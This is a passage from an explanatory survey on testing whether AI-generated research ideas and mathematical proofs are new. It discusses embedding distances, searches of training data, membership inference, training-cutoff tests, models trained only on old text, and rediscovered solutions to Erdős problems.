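| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ten related papers | 0.813 | 0.616 | 0.597 |

Plain distance did slightly better than the new algorithm in computer science but failed on the mixed set. Its AUC of 0.362 there means it usually ranked the new medical papers below the old computer science ones, presumably because medical abstracts lie closer together. If the mixed set had instead contained new computer science papers and old medical ones, the same bias would probably have made plain distance look excellent. The mixed set therefore shows that plain distance does not compare fields fairly, but it is a poor test of either method's accuracy.

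The choice of "non-novel" papers is a bigger problem. One is *Attention Is All You Need*, which in 2017 introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The algorithm can identify this idea as no longer new because so many later papers are close to it. Wang and colleagues concede that such famous examples may be too easy, and that recently rejected or incremental papers would be a harder test.

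Rediscoveries would be even harder to detect. The prior sources that reviewers miss are often papers that few people followed up, so an idea that repeats one of them may have few papers close to it and score as novel. Even an exact match would barely lower the average distance. If an idea's 50 closest papers all lie 0.30 away, *D* is 0.300, and replacing one of them with an identical paper lowers it only to 0.294.

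### How far AI systems move from the papers they start with

Distances can also reveal a pattern across many ideas. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 machine-generated ideas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology, and measured how far each had moved from its starting point.

Tang and Yang divided the fields into 155 research areas by grouping papers that cite the same earlier work. Each run began with the titles and abstracts of five related papers published between 2020 and 2025. One of the five systems was a single prompt. The other four were versions of The AI Scientist, ResearchAgent, Agent Laboratory and Co-Scientist, and they could also search for papers available when the starting papers came out. Tang and Yang ran every system with GPT-5.4 and with four open models of 8 to 35 billion parameters.

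On average, the AI-generated ideas were 0.322 from the midpoint of their five starting papers, while later papers by people who cited at least one of the five were 0.410 away. The AI-generated ideas were closer in all 12 fields. They were also more similar to one another. Two ideas from the same research area were 0.554 apart on average, compared with 0.599 for human papers, and this pattern held in every field except mathematics. The AI-generated ideas covered 28.5% of the following year's most common research keywords, while the human follow-up papers covered 36.5%.

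Tang and Yang then had a language model compare each idea with its five starting papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas posed a research question that was not in those papers, but 90.4% included a method that was not in them, so the systems mostly proposed new ways of answering questions they had been given.

The comparison with people is slightly uneven because the systems had to build on all five papers, whereas a human paper qualified by citing one of them, perhaps in a single sentence of background. Some of the human papers' extra distance may come from these loose connections rather than from bolder thinking.

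Distance also depended on the design of the system. The single prompt for an idea "grounded in the literature" produced the ideas closest to the starting papers, at 0.265. Agent Laboratory, which used a prompt for something "unlike anything seen before", reached 0.382 and closed most of the gap with the human papers. Yet its ideas were also more alike than those of any other system, so it seems to have moved away from the starting papers in much the same direction each time. Using a stronger model did not increase the distance, since ideas from GPT-5.4 stayed closer to the starting papers than those from any of the open models.

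### Near a field or identical to a paper

These results concern the direction of research and don't show that any of the 219,655 ideas was a rediscovery. Most good papers stay near the work they build on, and a modest change to a known method can still be new. The 90.4% figure also doesn't show that the methods were new to the world, because a method missing from five papers may be in a sixth, and an idea far from everything in its prompt could still be very close to a paper the system never retrieved.

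An embedding also compresses a whole text into one point, which reflects its topic as well as its method. "Semantic Resonance" and an original way of measuring uncertainty would probably both fall among the many papers on uncertainty, and no cut-off on distance would separate them. Spiesberger and colleagues found that even among the training texts closest to a programming exercise, most were not duplicates of it. Telling whether two ideas are the same requires comparing their parts, as the claim-by-claim checks do. Distance is more useful for choosing which papers to compare, or for following a trend over thousands of ideas.

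### Searching the training data for matching words

These measurements all use published papers. They can help show whether an idea is new to the world, but to find out whether it is new to the model, a researcher has to search the training data. The most direct way is to look for stretches of the model's output that appear there word for word.

No program could read trillions of words afresh for every query. A search engine called infini-gram solves this with a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the text, arranged alphabetically by the words that follow. For the text "the cat sat on the mat", the list is:

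- cat sat on the mat
- mat
- on the mat
- sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the mat
- the mat

The two occurrences of "the" are now next to each other in the list. To find them, the program checks the middle entry, keeps the half that could contain them, and repeats. A list of 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 steps. The method also finds partial matches. "The cat slept" would fall between the last two entries, and comparing it with them shows that the text contains "the cat" but not the full phrase.

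*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a tool built on this index for the Olmo models, whose training data is public. It covers all 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion *tokens* (words and pieces of words). The tool looks up the longest match that begins at each token of a model's answer, discards matches made of common words, and displays documents that contain the rest. This takes about four and a half seconds for a typical answer. When a model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool traced the line "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction. When a model solved a competition mathematics problem, the tool found a step of the solution word for word in the post-training data.

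A tool like this can detect a borrowed sentence, but it would probably not connect Semantic Resonance with its source, because the two share a procedure rather than wording. Programmers face a milder form of this problem when a model copies code and renames the variables. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, consider exact matching too sensitive to such changes. Their system uses embeddings to find the 100 most similar pieces of code, then ranks those by the fragments they share with the query.

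Gurioli and colleagues apply it only to exact and renamed copies. They leave out code that does the same job by different steps, because a model may have generalised from many examples, leaving no single correct source to find. A research idea made from common parts raises the same difficulty, which a better search engine would not remove.

### Searching the training data for matching content

Davydov and colleagues search by content and accept that the match may be partial. They define the novelty of an output *y* as its distance from the closest text *d* anywhere in the training corpus *C*:

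novelty of *y* = the minimum, over every *d* in *C*, of 1 − cos(φ(*y*), φ(*d*))

Here φ is the program that turns a text into an embedding. Because the formula takes the minimum instead of an average, a single duplicate brings the novelty close to zero, even if no other texts are nearby. This makes the formula better suited to detecting rediscovery than Relative Neighbor Density.

Calculating it for a whole corpus takes three stages:

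1. **Retrieve.** The team cut the entire pretraining corpus of each SmolLM family into overlapping passages of 512 tokens and embedded them. For each output, a program finds the 100 closest passages.
2. **Rerank.** The program cuts the output and those passages into pieces of the same length, from 50 to 500 tokens. A slower and more precise model compares them token by token, and each piece of output keeps the score of its best match.
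3. **Calibrate.** The program divides each score by the median score of human writing of the same kind and length that the corpus does not contain.

The last stage is necessary because even human writing that is certainly absent from the corpus is somewhat similar to it, and the amount of similarity varies with length and subject. A higher calibrated score means less novelty. If a piece of model output has a similarity of 0.6 and comparable human pieces typically have 0.5, the calibrated score is 1.2, so the output is closer to the training data than a person's writing would be.

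Davydov and colleagues first gave the models the opening 1,000 tokens of Reddit posts and academic papers to continue. SmolLM scored about 1, meaning its continuations were roughly as novel as the human ones, and the newer SmolLM2 was slightly less novel. When the models wrote without an opening, their output stayed closer to the training data, especially in short pieces. The prompt could explain some of this difference, since a model continuing an unfamiliar text can reuse its names and subject.

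On tests with correct answers, mathematics solutions stayed closer to the training data than answers to general questions, probably because there are fewer ways to write them. The larger SmolLM2 model's output also stayed closer to the training data than the smaller model's. But instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, made SmolLM2's output more novel on all three kinds of task the team tried.

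The finding about instruction tuning needs careful interpretation because the index covers only the pretraining data, so an answer learned during tuning can score as novel. When asked how many people were in its family, the tuned SmolLM2 model replied that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. This stock answer scored 0.52, which is very novel, but Davydov and colleagues explain that it reflects behaviour explicitly taught during tuning.

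Nonsense also scores as novel, and the team's filter for correct answers lets some poor ones through. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the untuned model answered that it is not harmful and scored 4.88, while the tuned model warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51. The reference answer is that gum passes through, so the more "novel" answer was also the less accurate one, yet the filter accepted both. Research proposals have no reference answers, so a system that selected them for their distance from the training data would risk favoring confused ones.

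The scores also depend on which human writing is used for comparison. Switching to a second set of human answers reversed the order of the two tuned SmolLM2 models, though tuned models still scored as more novel than untuned ones.

### Testing whether a model has seen a text

When the training data is private, a researcher can try to infer its contents from the model, which is called *membership inference*. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and it tends to predict a text slightly better if that text was in its training data. In the simplest test, the researcher measures how badly the model predicts the text, called the *loss*, and classifies the text as "seen" if the loss is low enough. In stronger tests, the researcher trains many *reference models*, some with the text and some without, to estimate what loss to expect in each case.

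Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests for whether a text was in a model's training data, using models of up to 12 billion parameters with public training data. For nearly every kind of text, the AUC stayed below 0.6, hardly better than guessing. Developers usually train on a huge corpus for only about one pass, so a single text leaves little trace. Unseen texts also overlap heavily with seen ones. In Wikipedia articles that the models had not trained on, about a third of seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data.

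Better tests help only a little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to see how well one of the strongest tests could work. Even with 128 reference models, its AUC stayed below 0.7 when they trained the target model in the usual way. For one small model, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained it twice on half the data, which suggests that repeated texts are easier to detect. Hardly anyone could afford to train 128 reference models as large as a leading commercial model.

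Rewording defeats the weaker tests almost completely. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in some training texts with others of similar meaning. They set the tests to wrongly flag 10% of texts outside the training data, and the tests flagged the reworded training texts even less often, at 2% to 8%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, found a different error in a model they had fine-tuned on news articles, where the test works much better. They set the test to flag 1% of articles absent from the training set, but it flagged 99.7% of the absent articles that had a near-copy there, such as another newspaper's version of the same agency report. When they replaced the near-copies with paraphrases that shared almost no wording, the test flagged 10% where it should have flagged 5%. Paraphrases had a clear effect in another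 experiment with heavier training, so the tests can respond to content, but after one exposure they respond mainly to wording.

Running such a test on a reworded proposal would therefore reveal very little. Testing the suspected prior source, such as the text of Lin and colleagues' paper, makes more sense. If the test confuses a paper with its near-copies, that is a serious fault in a copyright case, but it hardly matters here because the model could have got the idea from either version. A negative result would not rule out that the model learned the idea from summaries or later papers, and someone has to find the source before testing it.

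### What a match or a miss can prove

Finding an idea in the training data shows that it was available to the model, but not that the model used it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents that OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of an answer or as citations for it, and Davydov and colleagues say that their scores cannot support claims about where an output came from. To prove that the model used a text, a researcher would have to show that the output would have been different without it. Methods for estimating this exist, but they require so much computation that Davydov and colleagues know of only one team that has applied them to a complete pretraining corpus.

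Finding no duplicate is weak evidence that none exists if the search covered only part of the data. Suppose ten texts containing an idea are scattered at random through a corpus, and a researcher searches 1% of it, the share of Olmo 3's pretraining data that Spiesberger and colleagues searched. Even if the researcher recognised every duplicate in that 1%, the chance of finding at least one of the ten would be only about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). With 100 such texts, it would be about 63%. A complete search of the pretraining data would still omit the post-training data, the prompt and anything the system retrieved while it ran.

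### What developers of closed models could do

The systems behind the best-known claims of new ideas mostly run on closed models, so outsiders cannot search the training data. The developers could search it with OLMoTrace, which works for any model if the company running it has the full training data. The public version needs only one server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage.

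An index that searches by content takes more computing to build. Davydov and colleagues needed about 8,000 hours on high-end graphics processors to index the training data of SmolLM and SmolLM2, and the index filled about 20 terabytes. Once they had built it, analysing all the answers to one set of test questions took only about 30 hours of ordinary processor time and an hour and a half of graphics processor time. A leading developer's corpus is probably much larger, but the company could start with academic papers, theses and technical forums, where prior sources are most likely to be.

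A company could do all of this without publishing its data. A reviewer could submit a proposal with its suspected source, and the company could report whether that source or a near-duplicate was in the training data and how often it appeared. If there is no suspected source, the company could show the reviewer, in confidence, the few passages closest to the proposal. Liu, Blanton and colleagues caution that tracing tools can expose private and copyrighted text, and a limited service like this would reduce that risk. Even a dated list of the training collections would help, because a reviewer could check whether a particular archive or forum was among them.

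Outsiders would still have to trust a company with an interest in finding nothing. Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend settling questions of exact provenance with outside records such as signed manifests. A developer could sign a list of its training files when training begins, so that nobody could later remove an entry unnoticed. Without such records, outsiders can mainly check whether the source existed by the model's training cutoff.

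## Using dates to rule out exposure

A model cannot have copied an idea from a paper that appeared after its training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data. If the cutoff is April 2024 and a paper first appeared that September, any match between the model's idea and the paper has another explanation. Outsiders can apply this test to closed models, provided the cutoff date is right.

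A match with a paper published before the training cutoff counts against an idea's novelty, but a match with a later paper counts in the model's favour, because the model produced an idea that could not have been in its training data and that researchers thought worth publishing.

| | The idea matches a text | No matching text turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from before the cutoff | The idea is a rediscovery. "Semantic Resonance" matches Lin and colleagues' 2023 paper, and the model's cutoff was April 2024. | The idea may be new, or the search may have missed its source. Experts found almost nothing resembling 2 of Gupta and Pruthi's 50 documents. |
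| Texts from after the cutoff | The model probably worked the idea out. Models with cutoffs in June 2026 proved conjectures whose known solutions date from that September. | The idea may be poor, or nobody may have tried it yet. A proposed game-theoretic framework for AI alignment matched none of 27,589 later papers. |

Every idea needs to be compared with both earlier and later text. A match with a later paper is good evidence of ability only if no earlier text matches as well.

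### Matching ideas to later papers

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, built a score for research ideas on this logic. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For half of them it started from a particular paper and retrieved others from before June 2023. For the other half it had only the name of the topic. Jiang then collected 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025, and scored each idea in four steps:

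1. Use embeddings to find the 20 later papers closest to the idea.
2. Count a paper as a match if its cosine similarity to the idea (1 minus the cosine distance) is at least 0.96.
3. Give each match an impact score of 0.6*c* + 0.4*v*. Here *c* is the paper's citation count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *v* is 1 if the paper appeared at a leading conference and 0 if not.
4. Give the idea the score of its best match, or 0 if it has none.

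An LLM judge from a different family, Qwen3-32B, also rated the ideas out of 10.

| | Ideas with retrieval | Ideas from topic name only |
|---|---|---|
| Share with at least one match | 81% | 42% |
| Average number of matches | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| Average HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Judge's overall rating | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| Judge's novelty rating | 6.68 | 7.11 |

The judge rated the ideas with and without retrieval almost equally on overall quality, but rated those without retrieval as more novel. Among the ideas with retrieval, those rated more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound new. One example is the game-theoretic framework in the table above, which the judge gave 8 out of 10 even though it was too vague to match any particular paper.

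That may be true, but the HindSight score is too crude to establish it. Nearly all the similarities between AI texts in this study were between 0.91 and 0.98, and with a threshold of 0.93 almost every idea had a match. An idea that matches nine different papers can hardly be the same as all of them, so most matches probably share only a topic. The median idea with retrieval scored 0.403, almost exactly the score given to a barely cited paper at a leading conference. A typical idea seems to have received its score because it was similar to some conference paper.

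Jiang also did not compare the ideas with papers from before June 2023. An idea that restated a 2022 paper would resemble that paper's 2024 follow-ups and so score well. The judge would be correct to rate such an idea unoriginal, and the negative correlation would then be evidence of the judge's accuracy.

The model's training cutoff should also come before the "future" papers, but it comes after the first of them. Jiang wanted the cutoff to fall after June 2023 "with a safety margin", and Llama 3.3's cutoff is December 2023, so the model may have trained on the first six months of these papers. One showcase match, IP-Adapter, a widely cited method for steering an image generator with a picture, came out in August 2023.

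Liu and colleagues avoided this mistake with the ideas that later appeared in papers, since the model that generated them had a cutoff of January 2026 and the matching papers appeared after March. Freezing the literature that a system can search is not enough, because the model may have learned about later work in training. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) scores research questions drawn from a frozen collection by what the field did in the next five years. A related protocol, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), states that freezing the collection controls only retrieval, and it treats whatever the model learned in training as a "declared, audited threat", to be disclosed and checked.

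### Problems that people or machines have just solved

In mathematics it is easier to tell whether two results are the same. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected 110 questions that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. Each question had to be public before anyone solved it, and the solution had to settle that exact question. The team also rejected a question if they found an earlier solution. They stated every problem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, so two programs can mark the proofs without a judge.

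Publication dates alone could not rule out exposure, because a company can have a solution months before publishing it and could train its next model on it. For 55 of the 110 problems, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics, and 46 of those credit an OpenAI model. For each model, Yao and colleagues therefore excluded problems that the same company's models had solved, as well as problems with a solution dated on or before the model's cutoff. If a developer had published no cutoff, they used the release date, which is safer because a model cannot have trained on text from after its release. In 47 problem files, they also rewrote comments that hinted at the answer.

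Seven models attempted 40 of the solved problems, with three hours for each. In the closed-book condition they could look nothing up, in the second they could search only material public before 6 January 2026, and in the third they had the live web. The table shows the results when a program told agents that stopped early to continue.

| Model | Cutoff or release | Closed-book, all 40 | Closed-book, after exclusions | Live web, all 40 |
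|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | June 2026 | 7 | 4 of 15 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | 4 | 3 of 30 | 24 |
| Kimi-K3 | June 2026 | 3 | 3 of 33 | 15 |
| GPT-6-luna | June 2026 | 2 | 2 of 15 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 3 | 1 of 5 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 0 | 0 of 19 | 2 |

Without the live web, the models seldom succeeded, and mostly on the same three problems, which people had solved with short constructions. Including runs in which agents could stop when they liked, these problems accounted for 44 of the 53 accepted proofs in the first two conditions. With the live web, 167 of 181 successes came from attempts that had opened a page containing a solution.

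The closed-book successes are good evidence that current models can find some research-level proofs without copying them. The low totals are much weaker evidence of what models cannot do, because AI systems originally supplied the key mathematics for 27 of these 40 problems. A single three-hour attempt therefore clearly falls short of what AI can achieve.

Of the 40 problems, the 35 excluded ones had solutions available by DeepSeek's September date, yet the model solved only two of them from memory. If those solutions were in its training data, it mostly failed to reproduce them. This fits the earlier evidence that a few exposures to a text often have little visible effect.

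### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also choose a cutoff date first and train a model only on data up to that date. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the independent rediscovery of known breakthroughs as a general test of AI.

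Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis trained a model on text from before 1900 and tested whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report on a feature in *Nature*, Hla described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Usually it failed, producing sentences that sounded like old physics but didn't connect the phenomena.

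It is hard to credit the model with even the good answer, because Newton argued that light consists of particles, and a collection of old physics books would contain that argument many times. Hla also gave the model the thought experiment about a falling elevator that led Einstein toward general relativity, so a correct answer to that prompt would be partly Einstein's. One of the project's model pages, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, notes that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data", though Hla trained a stricter version without it.

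A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. So far, they report only that talkie can sometimes write a correct Python program when its prompt includes a few examples, and these programs are single lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that shifts every letter by five places, and it changed a plus sign to a minus to write the function that shifts them back. Python did not exist in 1930, so the model must have learned the pattern from the prompt.

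None of these models has reached a major later discovery, but they are too weak at basic science for their failures to be much evidence about whether language models can make such discoveries. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested several on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Their own TypewriterLM, trained on books and other texts from 1700 to 1913, answered 27.9% correctly, where guessing would give about 25%. Talkie managed 35.6%, and a small modern model 51.6%. On *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie scored about 23 points for knowledge and Gemini 3.7 Flash 98, although talkie was better at matching the style of a period.

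The supply of old text limits how far these models can improve. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A later cutoff would leave more text to train on. *SciTBERT* (2026) presents a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained on papers, patents and web text from no later than that year. The SciTBERT models fill in missing words and do not write proposals, but someone could train yearly versions of a larger model that can write them.

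Researchers can also avoid dates altogether. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws that no text can contain. 张 reports a related experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who gave a model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different incorrect law for each system.

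### How later text gets past a cutoff

A model trained on a historical collection can still be exposed to later text. Levine and colleagues describe models like talkie as "contamination-free by construction", but the same page shows an earlier version of talkie naming Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listing his New Deal laws. The larger version also contains information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. Later text can enter a collection through misdated documents and through modern introductions or footnotes in old books. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from their scanned books, and they mention an earlier model of nineteenth-century London that still wrote "Digitized by Google". Levine and colleagues also found that the newest software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts.

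The usual problem with dating recent research is that a result exists before it is published. A conference paper may have been online as a preprint for a year, and before that its authors may have given a talk, circulated a draft or put their code on a public site. A careful test should therefore date the result by its earliest trace. It should date training text by the latest time it could have been written, as *SciTBERT* does. Together, these rules minimize the chance of mistaking text written after a result appeared for text written before it.

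A cutoff date is useless for ruling out exposure if the model can search the live web, as the OpenFrontiers results show. Restricting search results by date is hard, because someone may have rewritten a ten-year-old Wikipedia article last week. Yao and colleagues therefore checked each result against the version of the page that existed at the cutoff.

A developer's stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, and post-training may add newer text. In an extreme case, Talkie's builders made its first training conversations from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. One version wrote listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. They kept an answer in its post-training data only if every word, apart from a short list of words like "the",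 came from a source passage written before 1914, and they used a program to discard the rest. Claude still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, which people then checked for modern knowledge.

Talkie's conversations with Claude are an example of a wider problem, that a model can learn from another model's output. A text written by a 2026 model can contain information newer than the date the student model's developer gives for its web data. Yao and colleagues' exclusions address this only for models from the same company. They still test Kimi-K3 on problems that OpenAI's models solved, as long as the dates allow it. Those problems would not be a fair test if Kimi-K3's developer had trained it on output from a model that had already produced the solutions or been trained on them.

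Some cutoffs are simply vague or wrong. Luo and colleagues point out that even for modern models the reported cutoff and the effective one differ. One way to check is to measure how much descriptions of dated events surprise a model, in *bits per byte*:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / (length of the text in bytes)

Luo and colleagues measured language models' surprise at descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, in bits per byte of text. If a model gives a 16-byte phrase a probability of 1 in 65,536, or 2⁻¹⁶, its surprise is 1 bit per byte. The historical models' surprise rose for events after their training cutoffs, while surprise stayed fairly level for Llama 3.1, whose training data covers nearly all of the events.

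This test can reveal a badly wrong cutoff date, but it cannot show that a particular result was absent from the training data, because a single leaked paper would not visibly change the curve. Talkie's average surprise also rises after 1930, yet the model contains information about the New Deal.

### Older sources and expiring tests

Even a perfect training cutoff rules out exposure only to later texts. Co-Scientist's phage-tail hypothesis matched a team's still-unpublished results, but most of it followed from that team's 2023 paper. Annotators also found some of Liu and colleagues' later-published ideas in older papers. Yao and colleagues dropped a problem from an earlier version of their set because its answer turned out to be in the literature already. In cases like these, the later researchers may have rediscovered the idea, and the model could have taken it from the overlooked older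 source.

When an AI-generated idea matches a later paper, it is still necessary to search for earlier papers with the same idea, and that search can miss sources. The risk of missing one is probably smaller for a famous open problem than for a research proposal, because many mathematicians have looked for a solution to the problem and would have noticed one, while often nobody has had a reason to search for the proposal's idea.

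Tests based on dates also become unusable as newer models are trained. The solutions in OpenFrontiers date from January to September 2026, so none of its problems would be eligible for a model trained on text up to the end of September. Only 5 of the 40 are still eligible for DeepSeek's model. For each generation of models, someone has to find newly solved problems, state them in Lean and check them for older solutions.

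Replacing the problems makes progress hard to measure. GPT-6.1-sol's 4 out of 15 and Kimi-K3's 3 out of 33 come from different selections of problems, and a newer model will be tested on different ones again. If it scores higher, the model may be better or the new problems may be easier. To tell which, researchers would have to run the older models on the new problems, which is possible only while the developers keep those models available.

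## Prior sources behind announced mathematical results

Research ideas in mathematics are easier to judge in one respect, because a program such as Lean can check a proof step by step. But the check doesn't show whether someone had already proved the theorem. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe testing a Google DeepMind system on hundreds of supposedly unsolved problems. They found it harder to find out whether a solution was already in the literature than to check that it was correct.

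### What "open" means on a list of problems

Much of the evidence comes from the Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, launched an online index of the problems in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which ones they had forgotten. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, and some of the solutions were years old. Feng and colleagues explain that "open" in this index roughly means at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one.

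In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that GPT-5 had found solutions other people had already published. Weil deleted the post.

The search was still useful, because these solutions were hard to find. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes several of them. Problem #339 comes from a 100-page paper full of other problems, which has about 700 citations. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem's web page. A 1984 paper solves #515 as a special case of a more general result, using different vocabulary and without mentioning Erdős. The solution to #1043 is a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper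 in German. Even the person who reviewed the 1961 paper for the standard database overlooked the solution.

A model trained on these papers could reproduce any of their solutions as if it were new, and few mathematicians would recognise it. Bloom, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, and others have since begun to also post on the site about searches that found no published solution. The GPT-5 paper calls such a post a "soft certificate" that none exists.

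### A count that fell from nine to four

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues gave all 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini model. The table shows how many problems remained at each stage.

| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 |
| Answer passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Human graders reached a clear verdict | 200 |
| Proof technically correct | 63 |
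| Proof answered the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 |
| No earlier solution known | 4 |

Fifty correct proofs did not count because the problem's wording, or Aletheia's interpretation of it, differed from what Erdős intended, often making the question trivial. For five of the remaining 13, Aletheia pointed to a published solution, so it made no false claim to originality. It produced the other eight on its own, but people later found earlier solutions to four of them. The last four are two complete and two partial solutions. One of these follows immediately from published results, and Feng and colleagues think none would merit a research paper by itself.

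The team at one point counted nine new solutions. That number fell as they searched the literature, again after they showed the results privately to outside experts, and again after they published. None of these drops was due to a mathematical error. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey that covers work up to October 2026, still reports five new solutions and eight old ones, presumably from an earlier version of the paper.

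Feng and colleagues describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty. They find it plausible that people discovered the remaining solutions years ago and didn't think them worth publishing. The answer to #1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realised that they had settled an Erdős problem. Outside the trial, an example in a 1947 paper disproves #707, which Erdős did not pose until decades later, so nobody could have found that paper by following citations to the problem.

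The team also read Aletheia's reasoning logs to make sure it hadn't taken the four rediscovered solutions directly from the published ones. Retrieval is therefore unlikely, but Aletheia could still have learned the solutions in training. Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without credit. Reinvention is also plausible, since the problems turned out to be easy. The logs can't distinguish between the two, because a model that learned an argument in training can write it out as if working from scratch.

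In the team's experience, human results are very rarely redundant in this way. The team suggests that the AI solutions are so simple that nobody would have paid attention to them if a person had found them. If so, the high rate of rediscovery is due at least as much to the choice of problems as to the model.

### The public register

The community register of AI work on the Erdős problems, which Tao set up, covers many more systems. Its latest data are from 30 June 2026. *From Solvers to Research* counts the entries by category, and these are the five that bear on novelty:

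| What the AI did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Worked with little human help, and no comparable literature is known | 57 |
| Worked with little human help, and comparable literature turned up afterwards | 24 |
| Worked with little human help, building on literature known beforehand | 37 |
| Worked with significant human help | 116 |
| Searched the literature | 77 |

The first two rows cover 81 problems on which an AI system worked largely alone and nobody knew of comparable literature at the start. Somebody later found comparable literature for 24 of them (30%).

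That percentage is only a rough guide. "Comparable" literature may contain a similar result rather than the same one, a problem can appear in more than one category, and the register includes partial, unverified and incorrect solutions. The register also doesn't show how carefully anyone searched the literature for each of the 57. An entry moves from the first row to the second when someone finds a prior source, so further searching can only raise the share.

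### Three searches with different results

Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Erdős problem #333 on Christmas morning 2025, believing the problem was the first of Erdős's that a language model had solved without human help. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Aletheia had found the published solution earlier that month, but Feng and colleagues had not yet announced their results. Barreto asked the site's members to put more effort into literature searches and admitted he had made this mistake twice.

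The source for #397 took longer to find. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and then GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, found the same one. Someone later noticed that the problem was a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A search of research papers would probably have missed it, since competition problems circulate mainly on websites and in practice material for students. Such text is likely to be in a language model's training data.

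By contrast, nobody has found an earlier solution to #728, which Barreto solved with the same two systems in January 2026. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, reports that the forum member KoishiChan, who had often found prior sources for other AI solutions, searched for one and found none.

The proof does closely resemble existing work, though. The problem is to determine how large *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, with a limit on *a* and *b* that excludes trivial answers. The proof turns this into a question about which numbers divide the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*. It relies on Ernst Kummer's nineteenth-century theorem that a prime *p* divides this number as many times as there are carries when *m* is added to itself in base *p*. For *m* = 5, the number is 252, or 2² × 3² × 7. In binary, 5 is 101, and adding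 101 to itself produces two carries, which matches the 2². The proof then shows that for most large values of *m*, the addition produces enough carries in every relevant base.

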